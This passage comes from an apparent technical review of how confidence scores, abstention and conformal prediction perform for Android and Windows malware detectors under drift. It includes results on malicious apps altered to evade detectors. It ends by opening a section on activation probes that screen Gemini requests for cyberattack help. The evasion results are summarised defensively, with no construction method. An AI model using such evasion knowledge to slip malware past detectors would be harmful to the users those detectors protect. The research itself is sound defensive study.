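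This makes the comparison between methods hard to interpret. At the same entropy threshold, one method might keep 5% of its verdicts and another 80%, and the first would usually look more accurate. Yumlembam and colleagues make the related criticism that the study did not fully evaluate which correct and incorrect predictions its thresholds accept and reject.

Still, for three of the four detectors, most verdicts with the most extreme logits were correct. Ranking verdicts by how extreme their logits were therefore helped somewhat to identify errors, even where the probabilities were far too high.

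### Apps from 2015 and 2016

To test the detectors over time, Li and colleagues retrained them on apps from 2014 and tested them on apps from each month of 2015 and 2016. They used the same 129,728 apps as the first TESSERACT study, with about 10% malware throughout, so the class proportions distort these results much less.

Balanced accuracy fell substantially as the apps got newer. Ensembles of DeepDrebin, MultimodalNN and DeepDroid initially outperformed the ordinary networks, but their advantage faded after several months. MultimodalNN with variational inference declined least, yet its balanced accuracy was only about 80%, the same as that of a detector that passes 98% of benign apps and catches 62% of malware. Li and colleagues attribute the decline to changes in Android's system functions and in the apps that use them. They did not separate the effect of these changes from that of new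 malware families, which other replays link more directly to lost recall.

Verdicts with low entropy were more accurate than those with high entropy, so discarding the uncertain ones raised the accuracy of the rest. But every detector except DeepDrebin and MultimodalNN under variational inference still gave mostly low-entropy verdicts as its balanced accuracy declined.

Abstention can appear to work when it doesn't, as it did for MultimodalNN with variational inference. Accuracy was high when the model kept only confident verdicts, but balanced accuracy was poor until the entropy threshold approached 0.9 bits, because the confident verdicts were mostly right on benign apps but mostly wrong on malware. Many of the model's correct malware detections had high entropy.

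Suppose such a detector classifies 900 benign and 100 malicious apps. It correctly labels 882 of the benign apps. It detects 60 of the malicious apps with modest confidence and labels the other 40 benign with high confidence. Its accuracy is 94.2% and its recall is 60%. If the operator accepts only high-confidence verdicts, these might cover 850 benign apps and the 40 missed malicious ones. Accuracy then rises to 95.5%, but recall among the accepted verdicts falls to zero. Analysts would find the 60 detected malicious apps in the review queue if they had time to check it, but the 40 missed ones would not be in the queue.

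The paper's conclusions are hard to reconcile. Its introduction says that uncertainty helps "to some extent" under dataset shift, but its section on later years says that calibrated detectors cannot cope effectively with change over time. The first claim fits the results for DeepDrebin with variational inference on the VirusShare apps, while the second fits nearly all the results in the test on later years, which is closer to ordinary use.

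In their conference slides, Li and colleagues add that uncertainty grows over time and can help detect dataset shift. But the measures the paper tracks month by month (balanced accuracy, log-likelihood and the Brier score) all need true labels. Although they show that the probabilities got worse, they don't show that average entropy, which a company could monitor without labels, would have risen in time to warn it.

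### Apps altered to evade detection

Li and colleagues also altered malicious apps from the Drebin test set to look benign to a detector while keeping their harmful functions. They used two attacks, each producing 1,100 altered apps. Because all of these apps are malicious, accuracy on them equals recall.

| Detector, ordinary version | Recall before | Recall under the stronger attack | Brier score under the stronger attack |
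|---|---|---|---|
| DeepDrebin | 96.1% | 0% | 1.000 |
| MultimodalNN | 97.8% | 0% | 1.000 |
| DeepDroid | 91.6% | 85.5% | 0.116 |
| Droidetec | 98.1% | 66.0% | 0.298 |

Recall was zero for all six versions of DeepDrebin and all six of MultimodalNN. A Brier score of 1, the worst possible, means that the detector was completely certain of the wrong answer every time. Temperature scaling made almost no difference. With it, DeepDrebin still gave the altered apps an average malware probability of 0.8%. An operator who withheld every verdict with a confidence below 99% would have withheld hardly any of the verdicts on these apps.

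Averaging ten networks or drawing weights from a distribution did not help, because all the resulting networks made the same mistake.

DeepDroid and Droidetec did better mainly because the attack did not target them. Li and colleagues designed the alterations against a separate network that used DeepDrebin's features, and reported finding no effective way to attack the other detectors directly. A detector with unusual features may be safer for a while, but these figures don't show how well it would withstand an attacker who had studied it.

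Under the weaker attack, recall was 65% to 70% for DeepDrebin and 84% to 90% for MultimodalNN, depending on the version. Variational inference gave the best result for both, although it had been the worst version of MultimodalNN on the VirusShare apps. It improved on the ordinary network by only 2 to 4 points.

Before the attack, the ordinary DeepDrebin had missed 43 of the 1,100 apps. Its Brier score on all 1,100 was 0.037, close to the 0.039 that 43 completely confident errors would give. Most of these misses were therefore probably silent failures, even though the data had no deliberate shift.

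Li and colleagues conclude that detecting such apps through uncertainty is an open problem, and they suggest in their slides that more robust features may be needed first. However, Yumlembam and colleagues cite a later paper, by Doan and colleagues in 2024, as showing that Bayesian models can detect altered malware without special training. The zero in the table shows that an uncertainty score can look reasonable under ordinary change and still be useless against someone trying to defeat the detector. That result covers only particular detectors and one attack, so it doesn't prove that every uncertainty score must fail.

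### Packed Windows programs

Malware authors pack their programs to hide the code from scanners, and legitimate companies do so to prevent copying. Yumlembam and colleagues trained a detector on Ember, a dataset of 1.55 million Windows files from 2017 and 2018. They tested it on UCSB, a dataset of packed files mostly from 2017 and early 2018. The two periods overlap, so age explains little of the difference between the datasets. Both datasets use the same 2,381 numeric features to describe each file.

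The detector averages the probabilities of LightGBM and an ensemble of ten neural networks. Yumlembam and colleagues first calibrated each part on held-out files, using temperature scaling for the networks and isotonic regression for LightGBM. Isotonic regression replaces each score with a value from a fitted curve that never falls as the score rises. Calibrating before averaging can change the order of the verdicts. On Ember, with a probability threshold chosen anew each time, it reduced accepted errors from 147 to 96 and accepted correct verdicts by less than half a per cent.

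The paper reports that F1 fell from 99.53% on Ember to 72.56% on the packed files. The second figure is doubtful, because one of the paper's tables gives 72.16% for both F1 and accuracy, while the counts elsewhere in the paper give an accuracy of 71.8% and an F1 of about 83%. The detector made far more errors on the packed files by any of these measures, but F1 probably fell less than the paper states.

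| Packed files | Called malicious | Called benign |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 207,867 | 2,000 |
| Benign | 85,881 | 15,966 |

Of the 87,881 errors, 97.7% were false alarms. The detector still caught 99% of the malware, but it flagged 84% of the benign files, compared with 0.5% on Ember. Presumably it had learned to treat packing as a sign of malware. A change in class proportions can't explain the fall in accuracy, since the detector misclassified about 0.5% of each class on Ember and at those rates would be about 99.5% accurate on any mixture of the two.

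The errors here were mostly false alarms, whereas those on VirusShare were mostly misses. A company that blocked 84% of its customers' packed programs would get complaints within hours, so this kind of failure is unlikely to go unnoticed for long.

### Conformal prediction with an ensemble

Yumlembam and colleagues then tried to withhold verdicts that were wrong. They adapted Transcendent's conformal method by using the ten networks' uncertainty, instead of the detector's probability, to measure how badly a file fits its predicted class. They tried three versions: the average entropy of the ten networks' predictions, the entropy of their averaged prediction, and the disagreement among the networks.

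The threshold for accepting a verdict comes from validation files. Yumlembam and colleagues considered Transcendent's 15% limit on rejected verdicts too rigid. They chose the threshold with the highest harmonic mean of two shares, the correct verdicts that it accepts ($A$) and the wrong verdicts that it rejects ($R$):

$$H = \frac{2AR}{A+R}$$

A threshold that accepts 95% of correct verdicts and rejects 60% of errors has an $H$ of 74%. One that accepts 82% of correct verdicts and rejects 82% of errors has an $H$ of 82%, so the rule selects the second.

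The rule gives equal weight to the share of correct verdicts accepted and the share of errors rejected, however rare errors are. On the Ember test files, the version with average entropy accepted 82% of correct verdicts and rejected 82% of errors. It rejected 56,258 correct verdicts and 1,222 wrong ones, or 46 correct verdicts for each error. A plain threshold on the detector's probability did better, accepting 91% of correct verdicts and rejecting 94% of errors.

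The case for the new method therefore depends on the packed files. The table uses the paper's counts, and the last column shows accepted errors as a share of all accepted verdicts.

| Rule, packed files | Correct verdicts accepted | Wrong verdicts accepted | Errors among accepted verdicts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accept everything | 100% | 100% | 28.2% |
| Threshold on probability | 73.9% | 52.0% | 21.7% |
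| Threshold on entropy of the averaged prediction | 41.2% | 24.2% | 18.8% |
| Conformal, with probability | 50.0% | 22.8% | 15.2% |
| Conformal, with average entropy | 34.3% | 16.1% | 15.6% |
| Conformal, with disagreement | 34.9% | 17.1% | 16.1% |

Ensemble uncertainty cut the share of wrong verdicts that were accepted from 22.8% to about 16%, which is the paper's main claim. The share of correct verdicts that were accepted also fell, from 50% to 34%, so errors did not become rarer among the accepted verdicts.

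Randomly discarding 31% of the verdicts accepted by the conformal method with probability would have worked as well as the new method. It would have left about 13,800 wrong verdicts and 77,100 correct ones, compared with 14,157 wrong and 76,826 correct under the new method. At the thresholds in the paper, ensemble uncertainty therefore made the system accept fewer verdicts without making it better at separating correct verdicts from wrong ones. A comparison at equal coverage might give a different result, but the paper doesn't include one.

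About 16.3% of the accepted "malicious" verdicts were wrong with either method. Among the accepted "benign" verdicts, 0.4% were wrong with probability and 2.8% with average entropy. The number of malicious files accepted as benign rose from 39 with probability to 142 with average entropy, out of 2,000. A security company would get no warning about these files. One possible reason for the increase is that the entropies come from the neural networks alone, while the probability also includes LightGBM's prediction.

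Yumlembam and colleagues also tested a prior network, an alternative to the ensemble that needs less computation. It is a single network that learns to give uncertain answers to unfamiliar files. Training it requires examples of such files, and because future malware isn't available, they used artificially altered files instead. The combination of the prior network, LightGBM and the conformal method with probability accepted 41% of the wrong verdicts on packed files. They suspect that the altered files were a poor substitute for real unfamiliar ones.

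### The share of withheld verdicts as an alarm

The same counts are more favourable for monitoring a whole batch. If new files resemble the calibration files, a conformal rule should withhold about the same share as before, so a rise in that share suggests that the inputs have changed. Yumlembam and colleagues also tested the detector on BODMAS, the Windows files from August 2019 to September 2020, which allows comparison with a milder case.

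| | Ember test files | BODMAS | Packed files |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong verdicts | 0.5% | 0.9% | 28.2% |
| Withheld, conformal with probability | 12% | 25% | 58% |
| Withheld, conformal with average entropy | 19% | 35% | 71% |

With both methods, the share of withheld verdicts rose far above its usual level on the packed files. A company would have known at once, without labels, that something had changed. But it could not have relied on analysts to check each withheld file, because even the smaller of the two review queues held about 180,000 files.

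On BODMAS, the withheld share also roughly doubled, though the error rate rose by only half a percentage point. Yumlembam and colleagues concluded from the high accuracy that there was no dataset shift between Ember and BODMAS. The scores suggest instead that the inputs had changed but that the change did little harm. The conformal method again worked better with probability than with average entropy. With probability, it accepted 76% of the correct verdicts and 20 errors, compared with 66% and 35 errors with average entropy.

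Yumlembam and colleagues acknowledge that their scores may fail when future malware families differ entirely from those in the training and calibration files. Neither BODMAS nor the packed files test this well, since the detector still recognised about 99% of the malware in both. The large rise in withheld verdicts on packed files coincided with many false alarms, and it is little evidence of how the scores would change if recall fell sharply, as it did for the Android detectors.

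## Simulated monthly deployment of Android malware detectors

Li et al. and Yumlembam et al. trained each detector once and left it unchanged. A company that runs a detector usually keeps updating it, and can use confidence scores both to abstain on doubtful verdicts and to choose which files its analysts should label for the next round of training. Researchers test both uses by simulating a detector's deployment month by month on Android apps ordered by date.

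### Early results with abstention and label selection

*Transcend* (Jordaney, Sharad and colleagues, 2017) withheld verdicts with low conformal credibility, which measures how well an app fits its predicted class. In tests on detecting Android malware and sorting Windows malware into families, this worked much better than a threshold on the classifier's own probabilities.

Barbero and colleagues later criticised Jordaney and colleagues' test for simulating drift by joining two separate collections of Android apps, which made the change unusually abrupt. The Kullback–Leibler divergence (zero for identical distributions) between training and test malware was 697, compared with an average of 190 in Barbero and colleagues' date-ordered collection of apps from 2014 to 2018. The original method also retrained the classifier once for every training app, which would have taken an estimated 1.9 years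 of processor time on the newer collection.

Their own version, Transcendent, needs 11.5 hours with one batch of calibration apps, or 36.6 hours with several. They calibrated it on apps from 2014, tested it on each later month, and reported that it outperformed other published methods of abstaining. But as the apps changed, it also withheld a larger share of verdicts than it was calibrated to withhold.

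In *CADE*, Yang, Guo and colleagues (2021) selected apps to label by their distance from the known classes instead of the classifier's probability. They reported that this distance was effective at finding drifting samples, and tried it for one round of labeling. In *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection*, Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) trained a detector on one year of apps. Each month, they labeled the new apps it was most uncertain about, retrained it, and tested it on the following month's apps. Without such updates, a classifier's F1 dropped from 0.99 to 0.76 within six months.

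The table shows their results with 200 labels a month. The linear classifier is the same type as Drebin, and HCC is their own detector, which selects apps by its contrastive pseudo-loss.

| Detector and selection rule | APIGraph: malware missed | APIGraph: F1 | AndroZoo: malware missed | AndroZoo: F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear, least confident verdicts | 14.1% | 88.5% | 40.3% | 70.2% |
| Linear, CADE's distance | 21.7% | 84.5% | 51.3% | 59.1% |
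| HCC, pseudo-loss | 9.4% | 92.7% | 27.7% | 80.5% |

With the same linear classifier, plain uncertainty was a better guide than CADE's distance on both datasets. Chen and colleagues attribute this to benign apps being the large majority. CADE's training treats two malware families as no more alike than a malicious and a benign app, so a new family can easily land among the benign apps, as half the apps of a new family called admogo did in one example. HCC's training instead pulls apps of the same family very close together, keeps different malware families within a margin $m$ of each other, and pushes malicious and benign apps at least $2m$ apart.

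Chen and colleagues also report needing an eighth as many labels as earlier methods. On APIGraph, HCC reached an F1 of 89% with 50 labels a month, while the best earlier method needed 400. The size of the saving depends heavily on the target F1, because the linear classifier reached 88.4% with 100 labels. If the target had been 88%, the measured saving would have been twofold.

HCC differs from the earlier detectors in its network, training and retraining as well as its score, so its higher F1 doesn't show that the pseudo-loss is good at giving wrong verdicts low confidence.

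### The AURORA replay

Herzog and colleagues built AURORA, a framework for evaluating confidence scores separately from the detectors that produce them. The October 2026 version of their study replaces earlier ones, which covered fewer detectors and described a threshold procedure that didn't match the released code.

Herzog and colleagues used an extended version of Hypercube, the dataset of Google Play apps that Chow and colleagues built. They trained the detectors on 67,953 apps from 2021, then gave them another 157,012 apps month by month, from January 2022 to December 2024. They used the first six of those months only to set a threshold, so the results cover the remaining 30. They ran everything five times with different random seeds.

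Ten detectors took part. Drebin, DeepDrebin, RAMDA, HCC and CADE are familiar from earlier tests. The other five are:

- Random Forest, which averages 101 decision trees
- SecSVM, a linear classifier that limits the weight of any single feature
- TIF, a network trained to rely on patterns that hold in every month
- MalCertain, which uses several uncertainty estimates to change some benign verdicts to malicious
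- DRMD, a network trained by reinforcement learning, in which it learns from rewards and penalties

HCC and CADE each appear with two confidence scores, their own and the maximum softmax probability. Drebin and DeepDrebin also appear inside Transcendent, with either one or five batches of calibration apps. There are sixteen combinations of detector and score in all.

Each month, the detector classifies all the new apps. It then selects 400 of them by uncertainty, receives their true labels, and uses those labels to update itself. The number of new apps falls from about 5,600 a month to 1,700, so 400 labels cover 11.7% of new apps on average.

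Abstention does not affect this loop. At the start of each month, Herzog and colleagues set the abstention threshold at the 2,400th-highest uncertainty score from the previous six months, without using labels. With that threshold, the detector would have withheld an average of 400 verdicts a month over that period. The number withheld in the new month can differ. For example, if 27,000 apps arrived in the previous six months, the 2,400 highest scores belong to 8.9% of them. If 3,600 apps with similar scores arrive in the new month, the detector withholds 320 verdicts.

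### Errors among the least confident verdicts

The table gives averages over the 30 months. Errors found is the share of a month's errors among its 400 least confident verdicts. Excess area, multiplied by 100, measures how far the ranking of verdicts falls short of the ideal, so lower is better. The next column shows the change in F1, in percentage points, when the detector abstains. The failure AUROC column compares the first six months with the last six.

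| Detector and score | F1 | Excess area | Errors found | F1 change with abstention | Failure AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DRMD | 43.5% | 5.41 | 30.6% | +0.1 | 0.74 → 0.62 |
| RAMDA | 41.5% | 6.15 | 30.1% | −7.3 | 0.62 → 0.62 |
| HCC, softmax | 39.1% | 5.36 | 27.4% | −13.3 | 0.64 → 0.65 |
| HCC, pseudo-loss | 39.1% | 7.12 | 17.2% | +4.1 | 0.62 → 0.48 |
| DeepDrebin | 38.5% | 4.53 | 30.3% | −7.4 | 0.72 → 0.65 |
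| CADE, softmax | 38.3% | 7.04 | 21.4% | −35.5 | 0.54 → 0.59 |
| CADE, distance | 38.3% | 8.20 | 18.0% | +4.2 | 0.56 → 0.51 |
| TIF | 38.3% | 5.68 | 27.5% | −18.1 | 0.62 → 0.63 |
| Random Forest | 37.8% | 4.99 | 29.6% | −13.0 | 0.72 → 0.64 |
| Drebin | 30.4% | 5.18 | 29.7% | −7.3 | 0.67 → 0.65 |
| MalCertain | 29.7% | 6.35 | 28.4% | −5.0 | 0.67 → 0.64 |
| SecSVM | 26.8% | 5.61 | 27.4% | −4.3 | 0.64 → 0.62 |
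| Transcendent, DeepDrebin, five batches | 38.4% | 4.70 | 26.7% | +7.0 | 0.71 → 0.61 |
| Transcendent, DeepDrebin, one batch | 37.7% | 4.87 | 25.3% | +6.4 | 0.71 → 0.59 |
| Transcendent, Drebin, five batches | 32.2% | 5.17 | 27.2% | +6.1 | 0.66 → 0.63 |
| Transcendent, Drebin, one batch | 31.5% | 5.24 | 27.2% | +6.0 | 0.66 → 0.63 |

At this review budget, every score did better than chance. The 400 least confident verdicts contained 17% to 31% of the month's errors, while 400 random verdicts would have contained 11.7%. Suppose 3,400 apps arrive and the detector misclassifies 280 of them, close to the typical 8%. Analysts who review 400 apps find about 86 of these errors using the best score, compared with 33 in a random selection. This is a useful gain, since more than one review in five corrects an error. However, the other 194 errors go unnoticed, whereas a score that ranked every error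 among the 400 least confident verdicts would have let analysts find all 280.

The scores beat chance by a larger factor when the budget is fewer labels a month. In separate runs with 50 labels a month, the 50 verdicts ranked least confident by the best score included 7.2% of the errors, almost five times the 1.5% expected by chance. With 400 labels a month, the factor was 2.6.

F1 was only weakly related to how well a detector's confidence scores ranked its verdicts, so a company can't infer the quality of that ranking from F1. DRMD had the highest F1, but DeepDrebin, a simple network from 2017, ranked its verdicts best overall. Of the half of DeepDrebin's verdicts with the highest confidence, 4.6% were wrong.

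CADE's distance score was the worst at ranking verdicts. Of the 1% of verdicts with the highest confidence, 16.8% were wrong, twice the typical error rate. An operator keeping the most confident verdicts would have had to keep more than about a third of all verdicts to get a lower error rate than a random selection. The score gives high confidence to malware that resembles typical benign apps. DRMD had a milder form of the same problem. Its error rate was 13.0% among the most confident 1% of verdicts and 5.5% among the most confident 10%.

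### How abstention can lower F1

In nine of the sixteen rows, F1 was lower on the verdicts that the detector kept than on all its verdicts. This is possible because F1 ignores benign apps that the detector passes correctly. With $TP$ detected malicious apps, $FP$ false alarms and $FN$ missed malicious apps,

$$F1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Withholding an error raises F1, withholding a correct detection lowers it, and withholding a correct benign verdict doesn't change it. A score that finds errors well can therefore still lower F1 if it also marks many correct detections as uncertain.

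Suppose 340 of the 3,400 apps in the earlier example month are malicious. The detector finds 90 of them, misses 250 and raises 30 false alarms. Using either score, 400 verdicts are withheld. Those withheld using score A include 27% of the errors and 50 correct detections, while those withheld using score B include 17% of the errors and no correct detections.

| | All verdicts | Kept with score A | Kept with score B |
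|---|---|---|---|
| Malware detected | 90 | 40 | 90 |
| Malware missed | 250 | 195 | 202 |
| False alarms | 30 | 9 | 30 |
| F1 | 39% | 28% | 44% |

Score A lowers F1 by 11 points and score B raises it by 5, although both rank the same predictions and score A finds more errors. If analysts review all the withheld apps and make no mistakes, F1 over the whole month is 59% with score A and 54% with score B, so score A is the better choice for a company that can review everything it withholds. If nobody reviews the withheld apps, score A's 50 lost detections are a serious problem.

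HCC's two scores behaved in much the same way. The softmax probability found 27.4% of errors and lowered F1 by 13.3 points, while the pseudo-loss found 17.2% and raised F1 by 4.1. The comparison is imperfect because the pseudo-loss withheld 16.2% of apps on average and the softmax probability 10.2%. Herzog and colleagues point out that F1 on kept verdicts doesn't measure how well a system works after analysts review the withheld apps. The nine losses are therefore a warning about abstaining without review and don't show that sending uncertain apps to analysts does harm.

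The loss of 35.5 points for CADE's softmax score is an extreme case. So many of its scores were tied that the threshold could not divide them properly and withheld 23.6% of apps on average, about twice the target. Herzog and colleagues left out the 31 of 150 monthly results in which fewer than 20 verdicts were kept.

All four Transcendent rows gained 6 to 7 points. Conformal credibility compares an app that the detector calls malicious only with other malicious apps. If known malware also tends to get modest probabilities, a borderline detection looks typical of its class and the detector keeps it, which probably explains much of the gain. With DeepDrebin, Transcendent found 25% to 27% of the errors, fewer than the 30% that DeepDrebin found alone, though the two also received different labels for retraining. Herzog and colleagues replaced Transcendent's thresholds, which require labelled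 data, with their monthly ones, so these results apply to its score and not to the complete system.

### Decline over 30 months

Every detector got worse despite receiving 400 new labels a month. Herzog and colleagues measured the trend in F1 as the median slope over all pairs of months, which a few unusual months can't distort much. The slope was negative in all 80 runs. F1 fell most slowly for CADE, by 0.81 points a month, and fastest for SecSVM, by 1.61. A steady decline at CADE's rate would total about 23 points over the period.

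The rankings deteriorated too. Failure AUROC trended downward in 13 of the 16 rows. For HCC's pseudo-loss, it fell from 0.62 to 0.48, slightly worse than chance, so by the end the score was no use for deciding which verdicts to doubt. The same network's softmax probability stayed at about 0.65 on the same predictions. Transcendent's ranking deteriorated faster than those of the detectors inside it.

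Confidence scores could still have warned of a rising error rate across the whole stream if they had fallen overall. Herzog and colleagues' comparison of threshold procedures gives some evidence. In one variant, they used data from the first half of 2022 to set a threshold that would withhold 400 verdicts a month, then kept it fixed. Because fewer apps arrived later, the number withheld would have dropped to about 300 even if the scores had not changed. It dropped below 250 in eleven of the sixteen rows, and to 104 for DeepDrebin. In these rows, uncertain verdicts became rarer as detection got worse, so an operator watching the workload would have been reassured.

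HCC's pseudo-loss, by contrast, withheld 1,159 verdicts a month with the fixed threshold, or 38% of all apps. A company would certainly have noticed and rightly suspected a problem, even though the score had become useless for picking out individual errors. This score was the exception, and a company choosing a score in 2022 could not have known which one would behave this way. Part of the change in scores may also come from the detectors' monthly retraining rather than from the apps.

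Resetting the threshold every month brought the workload closer to 400 but didn't hold it at that level. In thirteen rows, the share withheld was below target on average, and in twelve of these the shortfall grew. Falling arrivals explain some of this, because the six-month window always covers earlier, busier months.

### Better results on older datasets

Herzog and colleagues also ran Drebin, DeepDrebin, HCC, CADE and Transcendent on three older datasets. The table shows DeepDrebin with 400 labels a month.

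| Dataset | F1 | Errors found | Expected by chance | F1 change with abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hypercube, 2022–2024 | 38.5% | 30.3% | 11.7% | −7.4 |
| AndroZoo, 2020–2021 | 69.7% | 64.0% | 37.0% | +11.0 |
| Transcendent, 2015–2018 | 89.9% | 60.5% | 15.4% | +4.5 |
| APIGraph, 2013–2018 | 92.8% | 70.6% | 11.8% | +3.3 |

On APIGraph, the 400 least confident verdicts contained most of the errors, and abstention helped. Abstention improved results for DeepDrebin and all the Transcendent configurations on every older dataset and at every label budget. F1 was stable on APIGraph and mostly rose on AndroZoo, so the steady decline is specific to Hypercube.

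The older datasets are easier, partly because of the labelling thresholds and app sources that Chow and colleagues criticised. Hypercube avoids these problems, so its results are probably closer to what a company scanning Google Play would see. Training procedures also differed between the datasets, and the periods they cover hardly overlap, so the comparison can't show how much each difference matters.

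Finding a high share of a detector's errors doesn't necessarily make analysts more productive. With an F1 of 92.8% and 10% malware, a detector misclassifies only about 1.4% of apps, or 48 out of 3,400. Analysts who find 70.6% of these errors in 400 reviews correct about 34. The same number of reviews corrected about 86 in the Hypercube example, because low recall left many more errors to find.

The failures on Hypercube also have counterparts in the older data:

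- On AndroZoo with 400 labels, HCC had the best F1, 84.5%, and its pseudo-loss found 72% of errors, but abstention lowered its F1 by 33 points.
- On APIGraph with 400 labels, the 400 least confident verdicts by CADE's softmax score contained 8.0% of the errors, fewer than a random selection would have.
- On AndroZoo with 50 labels, DeepDrebin's F1 rose by 1.8 points a month while its failure AUROC fell from 0.76 to 0.46.

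The last case is a problem for anyone who checks a confidence score once and then relies on it, because accuracy rose even though the ranking had failed.

### Simplifications in the replay

Each detector receives its 400 labels immediately and without errors, whereas real labels arrive late and may be wrong. The Hypercube results, though already poor, may therefore be optimistic. The simulation also includes only natural drift, with no attackers adapting to the detectors.

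The version of HCC in the Hypercube test differed from Chen and colleagues' design in two ways. It trained without malware family labels, and it used softmax probability instead of pseudo-loss to choose which apps to label. On the older datasets, where HCC did have family labels, the pseudo-loss held up well in one case, with its failure AUROC on AndroZoo rising from 0.78 to 0.82 with 400 labels. The fall to 0.48 is a fair result for the score as tested, but it is weaker evidence about the original system.

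The study also can't show which score is best for choosing apps to label. A reviewer of an earlier submission, whose comments Herzog and colleagues reprint, points out that training on a correctly classified app can still improve a detector a lot, and that many misclassified apps may be near copies of one another. Settling this would require comparing the scores with choosing apps at random, which the study doesn't do.

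Herzog and colleagues say their results are specific to Android apps and Drebin's features, and they don't claim that one method is statistically better than another. Small differences between rows, such as 30.6% and 30.1% of errors found, shouldn't guide a choice of detector. The decline in F1 is much better supported, since it appears in every run.

### A detector that learns when to abstain

All these scores come from detectors trained only to classify, whereas *DRMD* (McFadden, Foley and colleagues, 2025) also trains its network to abstain. The network labels each app benign or malicious, or rejects it without a verdict. It receives a reward for a correct label and an equal penalty for a wrong one. Malware counts ten times as much as benign apps, which are about nine times as common, and recent apps count more than old ones.

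If the network would have misclassified an app, rejecting it earns a reward equal to a tenth of the penalty avoided. If the network would have classified the app correctly, rejecting it incurs a penalty of ten times the reward it would have received. The reward function can also include a fixed penalty for each rejection.

These rewards strongly discourage abstention. Suppose an app is equally likely to be benign or malicious, and either mistake loses 1. A guess earns zero on average, while rejection gains 0.1 half the time and loses 10 the other half, an average loss of 4.95. Under the printed formula, a network with the true probabilities would never reject an app, because one of the two labels would always have a higher expected reward than rejection. The rejections that did occur were presumably due to incomplete learning.

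The learned rejections were still useful. McFadden and colleagues tested DRMD on Hypercube and Transcendent, with Drebin's and RAMDA's features and three rejection costs. They compared it with the best of three ordinary detectors, each of which withheld its least confident verdicts, as many as DRMD withheld. Without retraining, DRMD had the higher AUT (F1 averaged over the test months) in 11 of 12 settings, by 0.19 on average. Its advantage ranged from 0.23 to 0.43 with RAMDA's features and from −0.02 to 0.08 with Drebin's.

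The advantage arose partly because abstention harmed the competitors. In another test, every detector withheld its 400 least confident verdicts each month, without retraining. On Hypercube with RAMDA's features, the best competitor's AUT fell from 0.34 to 0.14 with abstention. The best competitor also got worse in both settings on Transcendent, and improved only on Hypercube with Drebin's features. These results support Herzog and colleagues' finding that abstention can lower F1, though the test data and the method of choosing which verdicts to withhold were different.

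In McFadden and colleagues' test, DRMD itself improved in all four settings, for example from 0.61 to 0.75 on Hypercube with Drebin's features. In Herzog and colleagues' replay, it gained only 0.1 points from abstention. Neither test used DRMD's reject action, so that can't explain the difference. The data are a more likely reason. McFadden and colleagues used apps up to 2023 and counted an app as malicious if at least four antivirus engines flagged it. Herzog and colleagues continued to the end of 2024 and required only two, which brings in malware that fewer engines recognise.

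Learned abstention can also leave a detector with too few new labels. In one version, DRMD retrained only on the apps that it had rejected. On Transcendent with Drebin's features and the highest rejection cost, it rejected fewer than three apps a month. Its AUT was 0.54, lower than the 0.59 it reached without retraining. McFadden and colleagues fixed this by adding the apps the detector was least confident about until it had a set number of labels. With 400 labels a month, AUT rose to between 0.72 and 0.75, but the best ordinary detector with the same number of labels scored 0.07 to 0.11 higher. They ran each setting only once, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance.

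## Evidence from classifiers built for commercial use

Developers of commercial classifiers can work with data that outside researchers rarely see, such as millions of new files a month or real requests from users. Sophos, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI have each published a study using such data. All three tested their classifiers on recorded or constructed examples, so their figures are estimates of how the classifiers would perform in operation. Anthropic has also published an observation from a monitoring system in operation.

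### A security company's study of confidence over time

In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race*, Harang and Ducau (2018), who both worked at the security company Sophos, used confidence to measure how quickly malware changes. They collected 3 million Windows programs for each month from January 2017 to April 2018, about 70% of them benign, and assigned each file to the month in which it first appeared on a service that gathers threat data. They trained a separate network on each month's files and ran it on the files from every later month.

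The last layer of their network has 16 outputs per class, instead of the usual one, with a single softmax over all the outputs. Training pushes the 16 outputs of the correct class towards equal shares of the total. A class's score is the product of its outputs, scaled so that the highest possible score is 1. The confidence is the sum of the class scores.

With two outputs per class, the scaling factor is 4. If both "malicious" outputs are 0.5, the score for that class is $4 \times 0.5 \times 0.5 = 1$. If they are 0.9 and 0.1, the score is 0.36. Outputs for the same class tend to agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere, so unfamiliar files should get low confidence. Files near the boundary between the classes also get low confidence. For example, if all four outputs are 0.25, each class scores 0.25 and the confidence is 0.5. A low value therefore can't show whether a file is unfamiliar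 or ambiguous.

As the files got newer, the share with a confidence of 0.1 or less rose by about 1 percentage point per quarter, which Harang and Ducau attribute to new malware. The share with a confidence of 0.9 or more fell by about 4 points per quarter, which they attribute to the retirement of familiar malware. They conclude that most of the drift came from the loss of familiar files. But both shares include benign files, which were the majority, so new versions of ordinary software could explain part of both trends. Harang and Ducau also inspected clusters of unfamiliar files by hand and found benign programs as well as new malware families.

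The study also followed two malware families that the January 2017 network had never seen. The network was highly confident about 55.9% of the 20,372 files of WannaCry, a ransomware program, and detected over 99.9% of those, probably because WannaCry resembled earlier ransomware. It was highly confident about only 2.75% of the 138,429 HWorld files, and detected 94.3% of those. Low confidence was therefore a good sign that HWorld was unfamiliar, although about 220 HWorld files still passed as benign with high confidence. The study doesn't give detection rates for the less confident verdicts, so the network may have caught most of those files too.

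A network needed few examples of a malware family to become confident about it. One trained on a month of data with fewer than 1,400 WannaCry files was highly confident in its predictions for 97.65% of all WannaCry files in the study.

Harang and Ducau tested whether known families change by measuring how far each new file in nine common families lay from the nearest January file of the same family. Only one family, a worm called Ramnit-A, showed possible drift. This supports the view that family turnover matters more than change within families. However, the family names came from Sophos's own scanner, so the comparison would have missed any variant that had changed so much that the scanner no longer gave it the family's name.

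The researchers found that an unchanged classifier's confidence can fall steadily on a security company's data. Their results do not show whether its error rate rose as its confidence fell, and they left the relation between confidence and accuracy over the whole stream to future work.

### Probes for requests to Gemini

Companies that offer language models screen requests for help with cyberattacks, which often look much like requests from people defending their own systems. A second language model can check every request, but this may double the cost. A probe is much cheaper. It is a small classifier that reads activations, the numbers that the monitored model already computes internally for each token (a word or part of a word), so it adds very little computation.

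In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. Their findings shaped the probes that Google DeepMind has since put into production. The published figures come from test prompts, some of them real user requests with personal details removed and others synthetic. Every test set differs in some way from the data used to train the probes and set their thresholds.

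The most damaging difference between the training and test prompts was length. The probes were trained on short prompts. The long test prompts contained a lot of computer code, and some also included a short harmful request. The harmless ones averaged over 900,000 tokens.

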